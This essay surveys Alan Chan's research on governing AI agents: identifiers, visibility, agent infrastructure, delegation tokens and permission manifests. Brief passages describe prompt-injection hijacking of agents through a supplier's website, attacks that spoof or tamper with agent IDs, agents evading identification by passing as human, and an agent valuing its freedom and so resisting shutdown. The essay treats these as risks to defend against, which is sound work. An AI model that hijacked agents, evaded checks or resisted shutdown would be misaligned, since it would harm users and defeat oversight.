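# Alan Chan's case for preparing to govern AI agents before they are widely used

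## What Alan Chan argues and how his position developed

Alan Chan is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and technical standards can steer artificial intelligence. He earned his doctorate at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and is now a Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. His work focuses on governing AI agents, according to GovAI's *Alan Chan* page. He argues that before AI agents are widely used, society should develop ways to identify them, hold someone answerable for them and respond to the harm they cause.

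An AI agent is, roughly, an AI system that acts in the world to reach goals with little human intervention or step-by-step instruction. A program that plans a holiday and then books it is much more of an agent than one that labels photographs. Chan has developed his thesis almost entirely with co-authors, in four papers that appeared between 2023 and 2025. They are more tentative than a one-sentence summary suggests, and mostly call for research and limited trials.

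### What makes a system an agent

The fullest definition comes from Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a paper with 22 authors. They decline to draw a line with agents on one side and everything else on the other. Agency in their account comes in degrees, and a system has more of it the more it shows of four characteristics, particularly in combination:

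- Underspecification: how far the system can accomplish a goal without its operators or designers spelling out how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world with no human stepping in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its makers had built or trained it to achieve one particular, quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its makers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict a long way ahead.

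The paper's worked example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, clicks through to the papers, reads them, combs the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching itself. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the web, could already do this to some extent. Underspecification is higher because nobody tells the system which papers matter, and directness is higher because nobody clicks anything between steps. The system probably also plans more, because which bibliography to open next depends on what the last paper contained. The paper adds in a parenthesis that the user no longer has to choose the relevant papers, but also loses the ability to do so.

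Factory robots are a harder case. Many run for long stretches without an operator, and Chan and colleagues accept that this makes them highly autonomous. They deny that it makes them agents, because such a robot works strictly inside the factory and affects only the product it is making. This reason doesn't fully fit the four characteristics. Directness of impact, as they define it, depends only on whether a human stands between the action and its effect, and no human stands between a welding arm and a car door. A typical welding arm does lack underspecification, because engineers have programmed its movements in detail. This reading fits their emphasis elsewhere on the absence of "explicit or low-level instructions for behaviour", and it explains why they wanted a word other than "autonomy". However, they still state flatly that the robots have no agency, shortly after explaining that agency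 is not a yes-or-no matter.

### Agency without moral responsibility

Chan and colleagues keep the word "agent" for AI systems, though they agree with critics that it can help companies avoid responsibility for what their software does. Some of these critics describe AI agency as a myth that hides the people who design the systems and the workers whose labour goes into them. Chan and colleagues dispute the view that developers have full control over what their systems do. They quote a 2017 article in which Johnson and Verdicchio described what computational artefacts do as being "in the control of the humans that design them". Chan and his co-authors think this is no longer quite true of a system that finds its own route to a goal. They warn that people who believe AI systems cannot have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own agency to them.

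The authors treat agency and moral responsibility as separate matters, and their argument doesn't depend on whether a machine is conscious. They borrow from principal-agent theory, which deals with what happens when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose information and incentives differ from the principal's. Here people are the principals and the software is the agent. An employer who hires negligently can be liable for harm the employee does, even if the employer did not dictate the employee's every move. Similarly, a company can answer for a system it does not fully control. The authors add that economic incentives or a company's culture may also be partly to blame, so holding individuals to account is not enough.

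In the employment comparison, an employer can answer for an employee only if somebody can find out who the employer is. Software acting online may leave no trail back to whoever is responsible for it, and Chan tries to supply one in much of his later work.

### From anticipating harm to building infrastructure

Chan and his co-authors presented the 2023 paper at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and addressed it to the conference's research community, which had a record of documenting the harm that algorithms do to people with little power. They asked these researchers to also anticipate harms that might be slow and spread across society, or that might further concentrate power in a few companies. Chan and his co-authors claimed only that ordinary progress would probably produce appreciably more agentic systems, not that systems far more agentic than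 those already in development would arrive soon.

In 2023, Chan and his co-authors offered what they called a preliminary discussion of remedies, and some of it was tougher than anything in the three later papers. They suggested a threshold of agency above which the law could bar a system from finance, health care, energy, criminal justice or the military. None of the later papers proposes this. A practical difficulty did carry over into the later work. The community's best tool was the audit, but auditors usually examine systems that are already in use, so it would be hard to audit agents thoroughly before their wide release. Someone would have to be able to observe agents after release, and Chan and his co-authors did not yet have a scheme for that.

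In *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues assess three kinds of measure for improving visibility, which they define as information about "where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". The measures are identifiers that mark an agent's involvement, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Chan and his colleagues concentrate on agents in use because testing before release cannot account for how users and companies later retrain a system, connect it to new tools or wrap it in software that lets it pursue goals more effectively. They also condense the four characteristics of agency into one sentence: a system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world in pursuit of distant goals, and the less it needs people to step in or to spell out the method.

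All three measures depend on the deployer, the organisation that runs an AI system and offers it to users. The deployer need not be the developer. Microsoft, for example, built OpenAI's GPT-4 into its products. Because the deployer runs the agent, it can in principle see all the agent's inputs and outputs, so it can attach an identifier, watch for trouble or keep a record. The paper compares this with the ways people already monitor those who act for them, such as employers' performance reviews or the audits that shareholders rely on.

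Chan and colleagues do not demand legislation. They write in both the introduction and the conclusion that "rather than advocating for immediate implementation" they want to better understand the measures and how to limit their side effects, above all on privacy. They left open how specific an identifier should be, such as whether a bank should learn only that it is dealing with an agent, or also which one. They also left open what to do with the information, because people harmed by an agent may understand exactly what happened and still have no power to intervene.

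In June 2024, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued for identifying individual instances of AI systems. An instance is one running copy of a system with its own user and history of interaction, so two people's chat sessions with the same ChatGPT model are different instances. Information about a whole system should hold for every user, whatever each of them has typed, so a general safety report on a model won't reveal that somebody has told one instance to run a scam, or that an attacker has hijacked it. The paper compares instances to aircraft. Some facts are true of every Boeing 747, but each aircraft also has a tail number that can be used to look up its own history of incidents and maintenance.

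Instances are hard to define because people can copy and combine software. If a user has a chatbot regenerate an answer, the two versions of the conversation can develop differently, so Chan and his colleagues count them as separate instances. If a program stages a debate between two people's instances, they count the combination as a new instance too, since both originals can keep running. They admit that the separation between instances can fail, for example when two share a chip and a fault lets one computation disturb the other. Their everyday definition also leaves out memory, but by 2025 Chan and his co-authors had widened it to include an agent's memory and the tools available to it.

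They recommended only "limited experimentation with IDs", chiefly where an AI system can move money or contact real people. For instance, a company that lets AI systems make payments through its service might slow down requests that come without an ID but still let them through. The intended audience had also begun to change. The ID paper is full of web certificates and data formats, and its call to experiment is addressed to deployers and to service providers, the businesses that run the websites, banks or telephone networks that an agent uses.

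An ID lets a bank identify the instance it is dealing with, but does not by itself establish which person is responsible for that instance, stop a payment in progress or reverse a completed one. Chan soon discussed a wider set of tools. Filan (2024) interviewed him at an AI alignment workshop and published the conversation that November as *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*. It covered three categories of "agent infrastructure", with IDs as one item among several.

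The written version, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, January 2025), defines agent infrastructure as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that shape how agents interact with their surroundings and what effects they have there. The term does not cover what an agent needs simply to run, such as memory or rented computing power. Most safety research tries to change the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions. If that is like giving a driver lessons, infrastructure is like the traffic lights and roundabouts. The January abstract gives an example of why training alone falls short. Training does not assure the other party to a deal that some human will answer for the agent if its user orders something illegal, and an agent that follows its user faithfully might well follow that order too.

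Chan and colleagues sort the infrastructure by three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or someone else. It includes agent IDs, ways of linking an agent to a legal person, and ways of certifying an agent's properties. Interaction shapes how agents deal with others, for instance through separate channels for agent traffic or a layer of software that lets a person step in. Response means detecting and remedying harmful actions, through incident reports and through rollbacks, which void or undo something an agent has done. Chan and colleagues illustrate the scheme with an imaginary company in which agents do most of the work. Managers review what the agents do, agents from different firms make binding commitments to one another, outsiders can find at least one human who answers for each agent, and if an agent botches an update to staff pay,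 someone can reverse it.

Chan and his co-authors call their list an incomplete catalogue of research directions and "take no explicit stance" on the order in which to build things. They do give some considerations, one of which counts against prioritising agent IDs, the subject of the ID paper. IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a tool for checking or reversing an agent's actions helps even if few others have adopted it. A group with little money might therefore reasonably leave IDs for later.

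By the time of the infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues were addressing their suggestions mainly to researchers and developers who may want to build the infrastructure, with governments and funders as a secondary audience. They published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a technical journal, whereas the first two papers had gone to the fairness conference. Chan's biographies show a similar shift. Bennett School's *Alan Chan* page, which dates from his time as a doctoral student, gives his focus as "sociotechnical aspects of AI safety", while GovAI files the papers on visibility, IDs and infrastructure under "technical AI governance". Chan continued to address policy readers as well. In May 2025, Lazar, Chan and colleagues (2025) presented the work to them in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, published through the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. In *What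 Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, which he wrote alone, Chan judges that private actors are currently well placed to provide most of what agents need, though governments may still have important roles.

Since then, his research has included work on the analysis of incidents involving agents and on the labelling of agents' activity under the EU's AI Act. It now also covers the automation of AI research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics that would track how far this automation has gone and whether human oversight is keeping pace.

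## Why prepare before agents are widespread

Chan makes the case for preparing early across several papers, a talk and an essay. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Companies and governments will build and deploy more agentic systems.
2. Existing ways of holding people to account depend on knowing which person acted.
3. Training agents to behave well will not be enough.
4. Waiting until agents are widespread is costly.

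The argument depends on both premises. If agents spread slowly, society has time to learn from its mistakes, and if training made every agent safe no matter who used it, there would be little need for outside safeguards.

### The spread of more agentic systems

In 2023, Chan and colleagues gave five reasons to expect more agentic systems. One is economic. A more agentic system needs fewer people to run it, and because nobody dictates its method, it can find solutions that a person would have missed. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that used an apparently confusing move to help it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Another reason is military competition, since armed forces whose systems wait for human decisions may fear losing to those whose systems do not. A third is that researchers want discoveries and prestige. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying that "the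 prospect of discovery is too sweet", although he believed that political systems would use AI to terrorise people.

The other two reasons are weak regulation and "emergent agency", where a system becomes more agentic as a side effect of general improvement. For example, language models learn only to predict text, but researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt made them much better at multi-step reasoning, which helps with long tasks.

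Chan and his co-authors accept that AI researchers have a long record of promising too much too soon, and that nobody could be certain of overcoming the technical barriers. They answer sceptics by pointing to scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. These laws suggested that developers could make appreciably more agentic systems just by training larger models, without any breakthrough.

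Chan and colleagues would support restrictions on deploying agents, because they consider the likelihood of failure an "unfortunately weak" barrier to deployment. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and her co-authors had argued in 2022 that deployed AI systems often do not work. Companies had still repeatedly deployed faulty systems, and hype and heavy investment pushed them to continue.

Chan and his co-authors also answer the charge of techno-determinism, the mistake of treating technical progress as inevitable and so excusing the people who drive it. They reply that someone can campaign to ban a use of AI and also work on reducing its harm in case the campaign fails. They concede that harm reduction can itself make progress look inevitable, and they ask researchers to be thoughtful about how they frame it. A critic would naturally doubt that careful framing settles the matter for the later work on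 infrastructure, because a good way for agents to deal with websites makes agents easier to deploy as well as easier to govern. Chan and his co-authors list wider adoption among the benefits.

ACT-1, then in development at Adept, was one point of comparison for the 2023 paper's cautious forecast. It could reportedly find and buy an item online after a single typed command. Less than two years later, similar abilities were on the market. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which orders groceries and books flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser.

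People have also begun to use AI for official business. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help with government. Their definition of "agent" is looser than the one in Chan's earlier papers and includes ordinary chatbots that can search the web. In nearly all the cases they collected, a model wrote the text and a person did the rest. They saw no clear sign of agents navigating government websites on their own, but note that an agent filling in a short form may leave nothing for officials to notice. The prediction that companies would build and deploy more agentic systems has therefore held up, but this evidence reveals little about how much of the use happens without close human supervision.

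One of the five drivers, weak regulation, is less of a factor now than when Chan and his co-authors complained of it. The EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, became law in 2024, and Kolt notes that it mandates monitoring and, in certain contexts, human oversight.

### Finding the person responsible

Chan and his co-authors are more cautious about accountability than the numbered premise. The infrastructure paper says flatly that AI agents are not legal entities, but concludes only that connecting an agent's actions to a person or company "could help existing institutions accommodate agents". In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues note that regulators already monitor people and some automated programs, such as trading algorithms, and may need more information to deal with agents.

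Chan and his coauthors argue that agents could strain these arrangements in several ways. With nobody approving each step, an agent can take a string of consequential actions before a human notices. It can also start other agents to do parts of its task, and when they wrote the paper there was no method for detecting this. A single agent might give both financial and legal advice, which separate agencies usually regulate.

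They also imagine an agent that screens and interviews applicants and makes a company's final hiring decisions over a long period. It could entrench a bias that shows only when somebody compares many companies. This last case doesn't really fit the premise, because everybody knows which company did the hiring. Regulators lack a view of the pattern across companies.

Existing law already covers AI agents to some extent. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative 2006 summary of American common law, which classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On that view, an AI agent is legally a tool, and its user can't escape responsibility by blaming it. The *Restatement* qualifies this with "at present", and legal scholars disagree about whether it should remain the rule. Kolt also co-wrote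 the visibility and ID papers, so his agreement with Chan is not independent support.

Kolt uses the law of human agents as a guide, though he does not apply it directly to software. Under that law, a principal is liable when an agent does wrong within the authority the principal gave. The principal is also liable for negligence in hiring, training or supervising the agent. Kolt suggests that a similar rule could cover the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

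Kolt also finds gaps in liability law. Negligence normally covers only foreseeable harm, so it may not cover harm caused by an agent whose behaviour is hard to predict. If liability depends on how much control the principal has, an operator could escape it by controlling the agent less. Several companies may also have contributed to the same agent, and each can blame the others. Kolt would therefore look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

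Learning the user's name does not close any of these gaps, and "Infrastructure for AI Agents" concedes that identity tools do not settle who should pay. But Kolt's discussion of enforcement supports the premise. An employer can reward, dismiss or sue an employee, whose reputation may also suffer. These incentives do not work the same way on software that does not, by default, value money or reputation. Developers could try to build in such concerns, but an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down. Penalties therefore have to fall on a person or company that somebody can find.

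In much of the economy, it is already possible to find the people behind agents. Banks must check who their customers are, and a service that requires a login will by default attribute an agent's actions to the account holder. The infrastructure paper acknowledges both points. The difficulty is mainly with services that know their users only by a pseudonym, and with agents that deal directly with one another. So the premise that these people are hard to find is right for part of what agents do, and existing arrangements can handle a good deal of the rest.

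### Why training may not be enough

In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk at FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop, Chan addressed people who mostly work on changing AI systems themselves. He called alignment, by which he meant changing an agent's behaviour to make it safer or more useful, one of the approaches needed. But he expected some unaligned agents to come into use, because training may not carry over to situations that developers couldn't predict, especially when an agent works for a long time and deals with many different parties. Competing companies may also release systems before they are safe enough.

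Chan therefore asked for "a backup plan" that changes the environment as well as the agent. He explained that a chatbot affects the world through its user, whereas an agent acts directly. To defraud somebody online, an agent has to reach the victim and get money transferred. If everyone it approached refused to deal with it, the agent would have no effect.

The infrastructure paper's comparison with traffic rests on the same reasoning, but it also shows a weakness. A red light stops only drivers who have learned to obey it, and a speed camera works because a number plate leads to the car's owner. Similarly, a website's rules for agents will bind only agents that follow them or that the website can recognise. Someone being defrauded usually doesn't know there is anything to refuse. Chan said in the talk that enforcement was still an important open question.

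A stronger reason to doubt that training is enough is that a faithful agent could follow a harmful order. Kolt adds that even an honest user's agent might run an online shop profitably by buying goods that do great damage to the environment. Kolt wants developers to respond partly by making agents serve a wider range of interests. Better training could help with that, but somebody would still have to decide whose interests count.

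Interactions between agents may also cause some harm. The visibility paper gives the example of the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading programs entered a destabilising feedback loop. Testing each program separately might not have revealed the loop.

This is perhaps the easiest of the four premises to accept, since it requires only that some agents will be badly trained or badly used. Accepting it leaves open how to divide money and effort between improving agents and changing their surroundings.

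### The cost of waiting

The infrastructure paper's most specific argument for haste concerns "agent channels", separate routes into a service for traffic from agents. If a worm made of malicious text were spreading from one agent to another, a payment company with a separate agent channel could suspend the channel and leave its human customers connected.

When Chan and his co-authors wrote the paper, agents had difficulty with websites designed for people, so they would have had reason to use a simpler channel built for agents, with less delay and a higher limit on requests. Agents will need such channels less once they can use ordinary websites well. The authors conclude that encouraging the use of agent channels "could therefore be time-sensitive".

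That opportunity has probably narrowed. Operator already worked through an ordinary browser, and Schmitz and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors, no longer reliably identify humans. But the opportunity may still exist, because a website can make its agent channel faster than its ordinary pages or restrict visitors that behave like software.

Network effects are a more general reason to prepare early. Two agents can communicate only if they use compatible protocols, so each company that adopts a protocol makes it more attractive to the next. Google introduced its protocol for communication between agents with large enterprises as partners. Smaller developers may struggle to compete, even with better technology. So anyone who wants a particular safeguard in a common protocol has reason to propose it before the industry settles on a protocol.

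Not everything needs to be prepared early. According to the infrastructure paper, tools for making binding commitments between agents, for example, could wait until agents can negotiate complex agreements.

Network effects also make early mistakes hard to undo. The paper's example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which the internet's networks use to share information about where they can deliver traffic. The protocol cannot check this information, so any network can announce a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally sent its routing information abroad, which brought YouTube down worldwide. A version of the protocol with verification exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it. A network that leaves a common standard may lose traffic, and it benefits only once enough others have switched too.

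People who favour acting early can use this history to argue that engineers should have added verification before the whole internet depended on the protocol. People who favour waiting can reply that engineers did build early, and everyone has had to live with what they left out. Chan and his co-authors respond that agent infrastructure needs good update procedures.

The risk of lock-in is also a reason to prefer the limited trials Chan usually recommends, because a small trial creates few of the dependencies that make a mistake permanent. However, a small trial will also do little to displace a protocol that large companies already support.

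### Whether markets will build it anyway

If controllable, trustworthy agents are more valuable, companies have a commercial reason to build them, and perhaps nobody else needs to prepare. Chan largely agrees in his essay on the role of governments. He expects customers to prefer agents whose permissions they can limit and whose mistakes they can undo. He also expects websites to want to keep out malicious agents while letting in those that make purchases. He points out that private companies championed encryption of web traffic.

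Chan identifies only one gap that clearly requires government involvement. A business may want its agent to show an official ID to a supplier. Contractors can write the protocol for this, but the government has to provide access to the system that verifies the ID, for example by publishing a cryptographic key.

The case for government involvement is also stronger for systemic risks, because customers rarely choose a product for its effect on economic stability. Chan imagines several businesses using the same company's agent to manage their inventory. An attacker could hijack all of these agents at once by planting a single prompt injection (text written to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions) on a supplier's website.

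To manage such risks, companies could pool anonymised information about how agents behave, and authorities could prepare "circuit breakers" to restrict agents in an emergency. Finance has both kinds of safeguard, but the United States created its Financial Stability Oversight Council only after the 2008 crisis and standardised circuit breakers only after the crash of 1987. Chan uses these cases to show that markets may not provide enough protection. They also show that governments tend to wait for a disaster before acting, and that safeguards introduced afterwards can still be useful.

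The essay can be reconciled with his FAR.AI talk, in which competition leads companies to neglect safety, if customers pay for safeguards that protect themselves but pay much less for those that protect strangers. Chan still writes that "significant intervention does not currently seem to be warranted". Apart from opening up ID verification, he wants governments to monitor whether private infrastructure is secure, works with competing systems and treats all agents fairly. He admits that his analysis assumes companies respond fairly rationally to incentives, and that governments may lack the skill to do better where companies fail.

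The objection about markets is therefore stronger against a call for a large public programme than against Chan's position, because on his account private companies would do most of the preparing.

### When use outruns preparation

Government services offer an early chance to see what happens when people adopt AI faster than institutions adapt. Schmitz and colleagues define "agentic flooding" as AI agents increasing the number or complexity of requests to a service enough to substantially strain it. They looked for it in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as courts, taxes and benefits.

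A language model first proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Further model calls searched the web for evidence and reviewed each case, and the first author checked the results. To get into the dataset, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributing the change to AI. 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, met all three conditions. Government officials made the attribution in 58 of them.

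In 87% of the cases, the cause was legally sophisticated text that took little effort to produce. Requests became more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, reported a 55% rise in cases in 2025 and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some letters in the German cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. Most people in the dataset acted in good faith, though some Brazilians tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

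So far, the strain has been moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for larger budgets, but consider acute collapse unlikely. The measures governments took appeared to work. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities used internet addresses to block some submissions to a public consultation.

The main problem with being unprepared may be that governments have only blunt tools. They can introduce a fee quickly, but fees and compulsory appointments deter poorer and more vulnerable people most. Redesigning a service would avoid this, but it can take years and is unlikely to be feasible once a surge has begun. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend that governments find out now which services are most exposed, connect those services to digital identity systems and clarify which responses are legal.

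The study can't show how much of the extra demand AI caused, or how common flooding is. Only 25 cases have figures for demand over time, and in some of the plotted series, demand began rising before the release of ChatGPT. Requiring a public attribution probably excluded many real cases and may have let in some false ones. Schmitz and colleagues did not compare prepared services with unprepared ones, so their argument that preparation would have helped rests on theory and on earlier surges in demand.

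The cases also only partly support Chan's emphasis on identifying who is behind an agent. Someone who sues over a refused benefit already has to tell the court who they are. Digital identity would let a service limit how many requests each person makes and would make organised abuse harder, but it would not shorten a 4,000-page letter. South Korea already has a mandatory digital identity system, yet the dataset includes a case there in which civil claims became more complex.

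## Identifying agents and making identification stick

An agent ID consists of a unique identifier for one instance of an AI system, plus information about that instance or links to that information. Chan and his co-authors would try out agent IDs mainly where AI systems move money or contact people.

### What an agent ID contains

In the ID paper's simple version, the deployer issues the ID. The identifier has a system part, which is the same for every instance of a product, and an instance part, which is unique. In the invented identifier "assistant4:82c1", "assistant4" would be the product and "82c1" one user's session. A new chat gets a new instance part, but a reopened chat keeps its old one because its history may help explain what the instance does next.

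Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest linking an instance's ID to a system card (a document about the system's abilities and known faults), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created the instance or were created by it. When an agent has split a job among sub-agents, an investigator who finds one sub-agent can use the linked IDs to find the rest. But users can evade the links by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand. To catch this, a deployer would have to compare the contents of a user's sessions. Chan and colleagues think that this, like putting the user's identity in the ID, may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

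Existing tools do parts of this job. A watermark is a hidden signal that AI produced a text or image, but it doesn't identify the instance. A CAPTCHA is meant to detect visitors that aren't human, but it doesn't identify them. An API token, a key that software presents to a service, identifies a user or device only to that service, so an airline and a hotel couldn't tell from their tokens that they were dealing with the same agent. A user account separates one person's activity from another's, but if someone runs ten agents through one account, the account won't show which agent went wrong.

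An ID is worth little if anyone can fake it. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks, and existing technology offers a defence against each:

- Tampering: an attacker alters a genuine ID on its way to the recipient. TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, guards against this.
- ID spoofing: an attacker writes a false ID and claims that a reputable deployer issued it. The deployer can add a digital signature, which only the deployer can produce but anyone can check.
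- Instance spoofing: an attacker copies a genuine ID onto a different agent. The deployer can bind the ID cryptographically to particular outputs, in the way that C2PA, a standard for recording where media came from, binds a record to an image.

A genuine ID can still contain false information. OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the model's system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have passed every check and misled the reader. The paper leaves aside when to trust the issuer.

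### Identity binding and certification

Identity binding links an agent or its actions to the verified identity of a person or company. An ID can do this without revealing a name. According to the infrastructure paper, a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when needed, for instance for legal action. The binding could also cover people or companies other than the user, such as a manager who reviews the agent's work or a company that insures it.

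One purpose of identification is to stop a single person from posing as many. In one example from the paper, someone defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. The fraud would have been harder if every account had been linked to a verified person.

Certification deals with what an agent is like. An auditor might vouch that an agent deletes sensitive information after use, or that a person regularly reviews its actions. Chan and his co-authors cite a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but often did no checks at all. In 2009 Edelman presented evidence that certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The likely reason is adverse selection, since a dubious site has more to gain from a seal of approval than a site that people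 already trust.

TRUSTe's seals were genuine, so better cryptography would not have helped. Chan and his co-authors suggest overseeing certifiers and making them disclose how they work. They also want certificates to contain only claims that are feasible to check, which probably rules out a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule. Even feasible checks could be intrusive. To certify that nobody has hijacked an agent, an auditor might have to read everything the agent has read and written.

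### From a scam call to a suspect

The ID paper uses telephone fraud to show how these parts work together. The numbers here are invented. A scammer tells an agent to defraud people by telephone, and the agent creates three sub-agents, which make 40 calls each. The telephone company requires an ID from each sub-agent before connecting it, and stores the ID in the record of every call.

Of the 120 people who answer, four complain. The telephone company looks up the four calls and finds the IDs of all three sub-agents, each linked to the same original agent. The police take this to the deployers, perhaps with a warrant, whose logs lead to the account behind the original agent. If the deployer has checked who owns the account, the police learn the owner's name. The telephone company can also search its records for the other 116 calls and warn the people who answered them.

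The police could do much of this without IDs. If the telephone company had recorded the sub-agents' IP addresses, the police could ask internet providers who was using them, again perhaps with a warrant. IP addresses don't reliably identify an agent, because they can change and several people can share one. Still, Chan and colleagues concede that in this case IDs might only save time and "not necessarily enable something that was otherwise impossible".

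The value of that time depends on how many cases there are. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) agree that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents, but they expect agents to cause more incidents than investigators can handle, because each case requires a separate inquiry across several organisations.

### Getting agents to show their IDs

The telephone company in the example could demand IDs because the sub-agents needed its network. Chan and colleagues rely on this kind of leverage, since a scammer will not volunteer an ID. They suggest that service providers slow down requests that lack an ID and offer AI systems convenient interfaces that require one. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs when AI systems make large transfers.

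An agent can avoid an ID requirement by passing as a human. A website could treat any visitor that works faster than a person as an agent, but the agent could slow down. That would limit the harm it does per hour, unless its owner has many accounts. "Infrastructure for AI Agents" points out that a website that also serves ordinary software can't turn away everything without an ID, because those programs don't have IDs.

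People who run agents on their own machines have no deployer to issue an ID, so they might lose access to services or have to switch to a commercial deployer. Chan and colleagues propose a service modeled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. The new service could supply IDs to anyone who runs an agent.

This would help more with access than with accountability. A basic website certificate shows that visitors have reached the right address, not that the owner is honest. An automatic ID could similarly show that two actions came from the same agent, but an owner with something to hide could discard the ID and request another. To prevent that, the service would have to check who its applicants are, which Let's Encrypt does not do.

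People could also lend their IDs. Chan and colleagues expect some reluctance, because a borrower could do lasting damage to an ID's reputation. But they see no easy way to stop someone with a good ID from buying something for someone else, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors. Thieves could also use a stolen ID to incriminate its owner, so Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

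Partly because of these burdens and risks, they would limit any ID requirement to high-stakes services. This makes the proposal much easier to defend, but it also reduces what IDs can add. Banks already know their customers, so IDs would add more to telephone calls and online messages, where recipients may know nothing about who is contacting them.

### Proving that an agent has permission

A service may care more about whether a real customer sent an agent than about which agent it is. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which Chan co-wrote, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) adapt two widely used standards to check this. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, for example so that a calendar can read flight bookings. OpenID Connect adds information about who the person is, and many websites use it to let people log in with a Google account.

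Their scheme uses three tokens, small digital documents that a service can verify. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and records what the agent may do and when the permission expires. A traveller could authorise an agent to spend up to a fixed sum on a booking site that already stores their card, instead of pasting the card number into a prompt and asking the agent to keep to a budget.

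South and colleagues do not trust a language model to enforce such limits, because an attacker might persuade it to ignore them. In their proposal, a model would translate the user's plain instructions into exact rules about which files or services the agent can reach, the user would approve the rules, and ordinary software would enforce them. A hijacked agent could still misuse the files and services it was allowed to reach, but only those. The approval step is the weak point, since people who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

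The scheme might also affect who bears the loss from an error. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, two parties can agree on a security procedure. If one of them doesn't follow it and misses an error it would have caught, the other may be able to avoid the effect of that error. South and colleagues think verified delegation could serve as such a procedure. That would give honest businesses, but not fraudsters, a legal reason to use it voluntarily.

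Standards do not yet adequately support agents that delegate to other agents. *AI Identity* (April 2026), a survey, explains that OAuth assumes a person who gives consent at the time and a single step from one program to one service. The survey found no widely deployed token format that lets a service verify a whole chain of delegation, and a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, was still at an early stage. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes adding delegation chains to OpenID Connect. But there is no common format yet for the links between sub-agents and their original agent, on which the scam example depends.

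### Who controls access

The protocols that companies have adopted do narrower jobs. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and the company's Claude for Chrome uses it to work in the browser. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate and pass tasks to one another. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has a system called Pay per Crawl that charges recognised crawlers for access. A draft standard called Web Bot Auth lets a company sign its agents' web requests. By November 2025, Amazon was previewing support for it in a browser tool for agents, where signing would mean fewer CAPTCHAs for customers' agents.

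Anyone who wants the web to stay open to all software has reason to object, because if websites admit only agents that a few large companies recognise, those companies will decide whose software can use the web. In the ID paper, Chan and his co-authors accept that agents without IDs could end up at a severe disadvantage, leaving users little choice but to get one. They also hope that IDs will spread without central enforcement, as encrypted web connections did when browsers and search engines pushed for them. That success depended on the kind of power that worries critics. South and colleagues add that a login provider such as Google could track a person's agents across services. They suggest credentials that don't pass through a single provider, but these would take more work to deploy at scale.

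*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how, even without new measures, websites already block anything that looks automated, including useful tools such as those for people with disabilities. The paper proposes a small file in which a website lists what agents may do. A website might let an agent post ten times an hour, require "bot" at the end of its username, or tell it to ask a human before following links.

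The file needs no ID, login or central platform. It is modeled on robots.txt, a file that websites have used since 1994 to tell web crawlers which pages to avoid. Major search engines generally obey robots.txt, while scrapers built to collect as much data as possible often don't. Marro and colleagues expect a similar split among agents. They don't try to enforce the rules, and want websites to concentrate on blocking the agents that break them. They built a software library that reads the file and stops an agent before it clicks a forbidden button, but the agent's owner can switch the library off.

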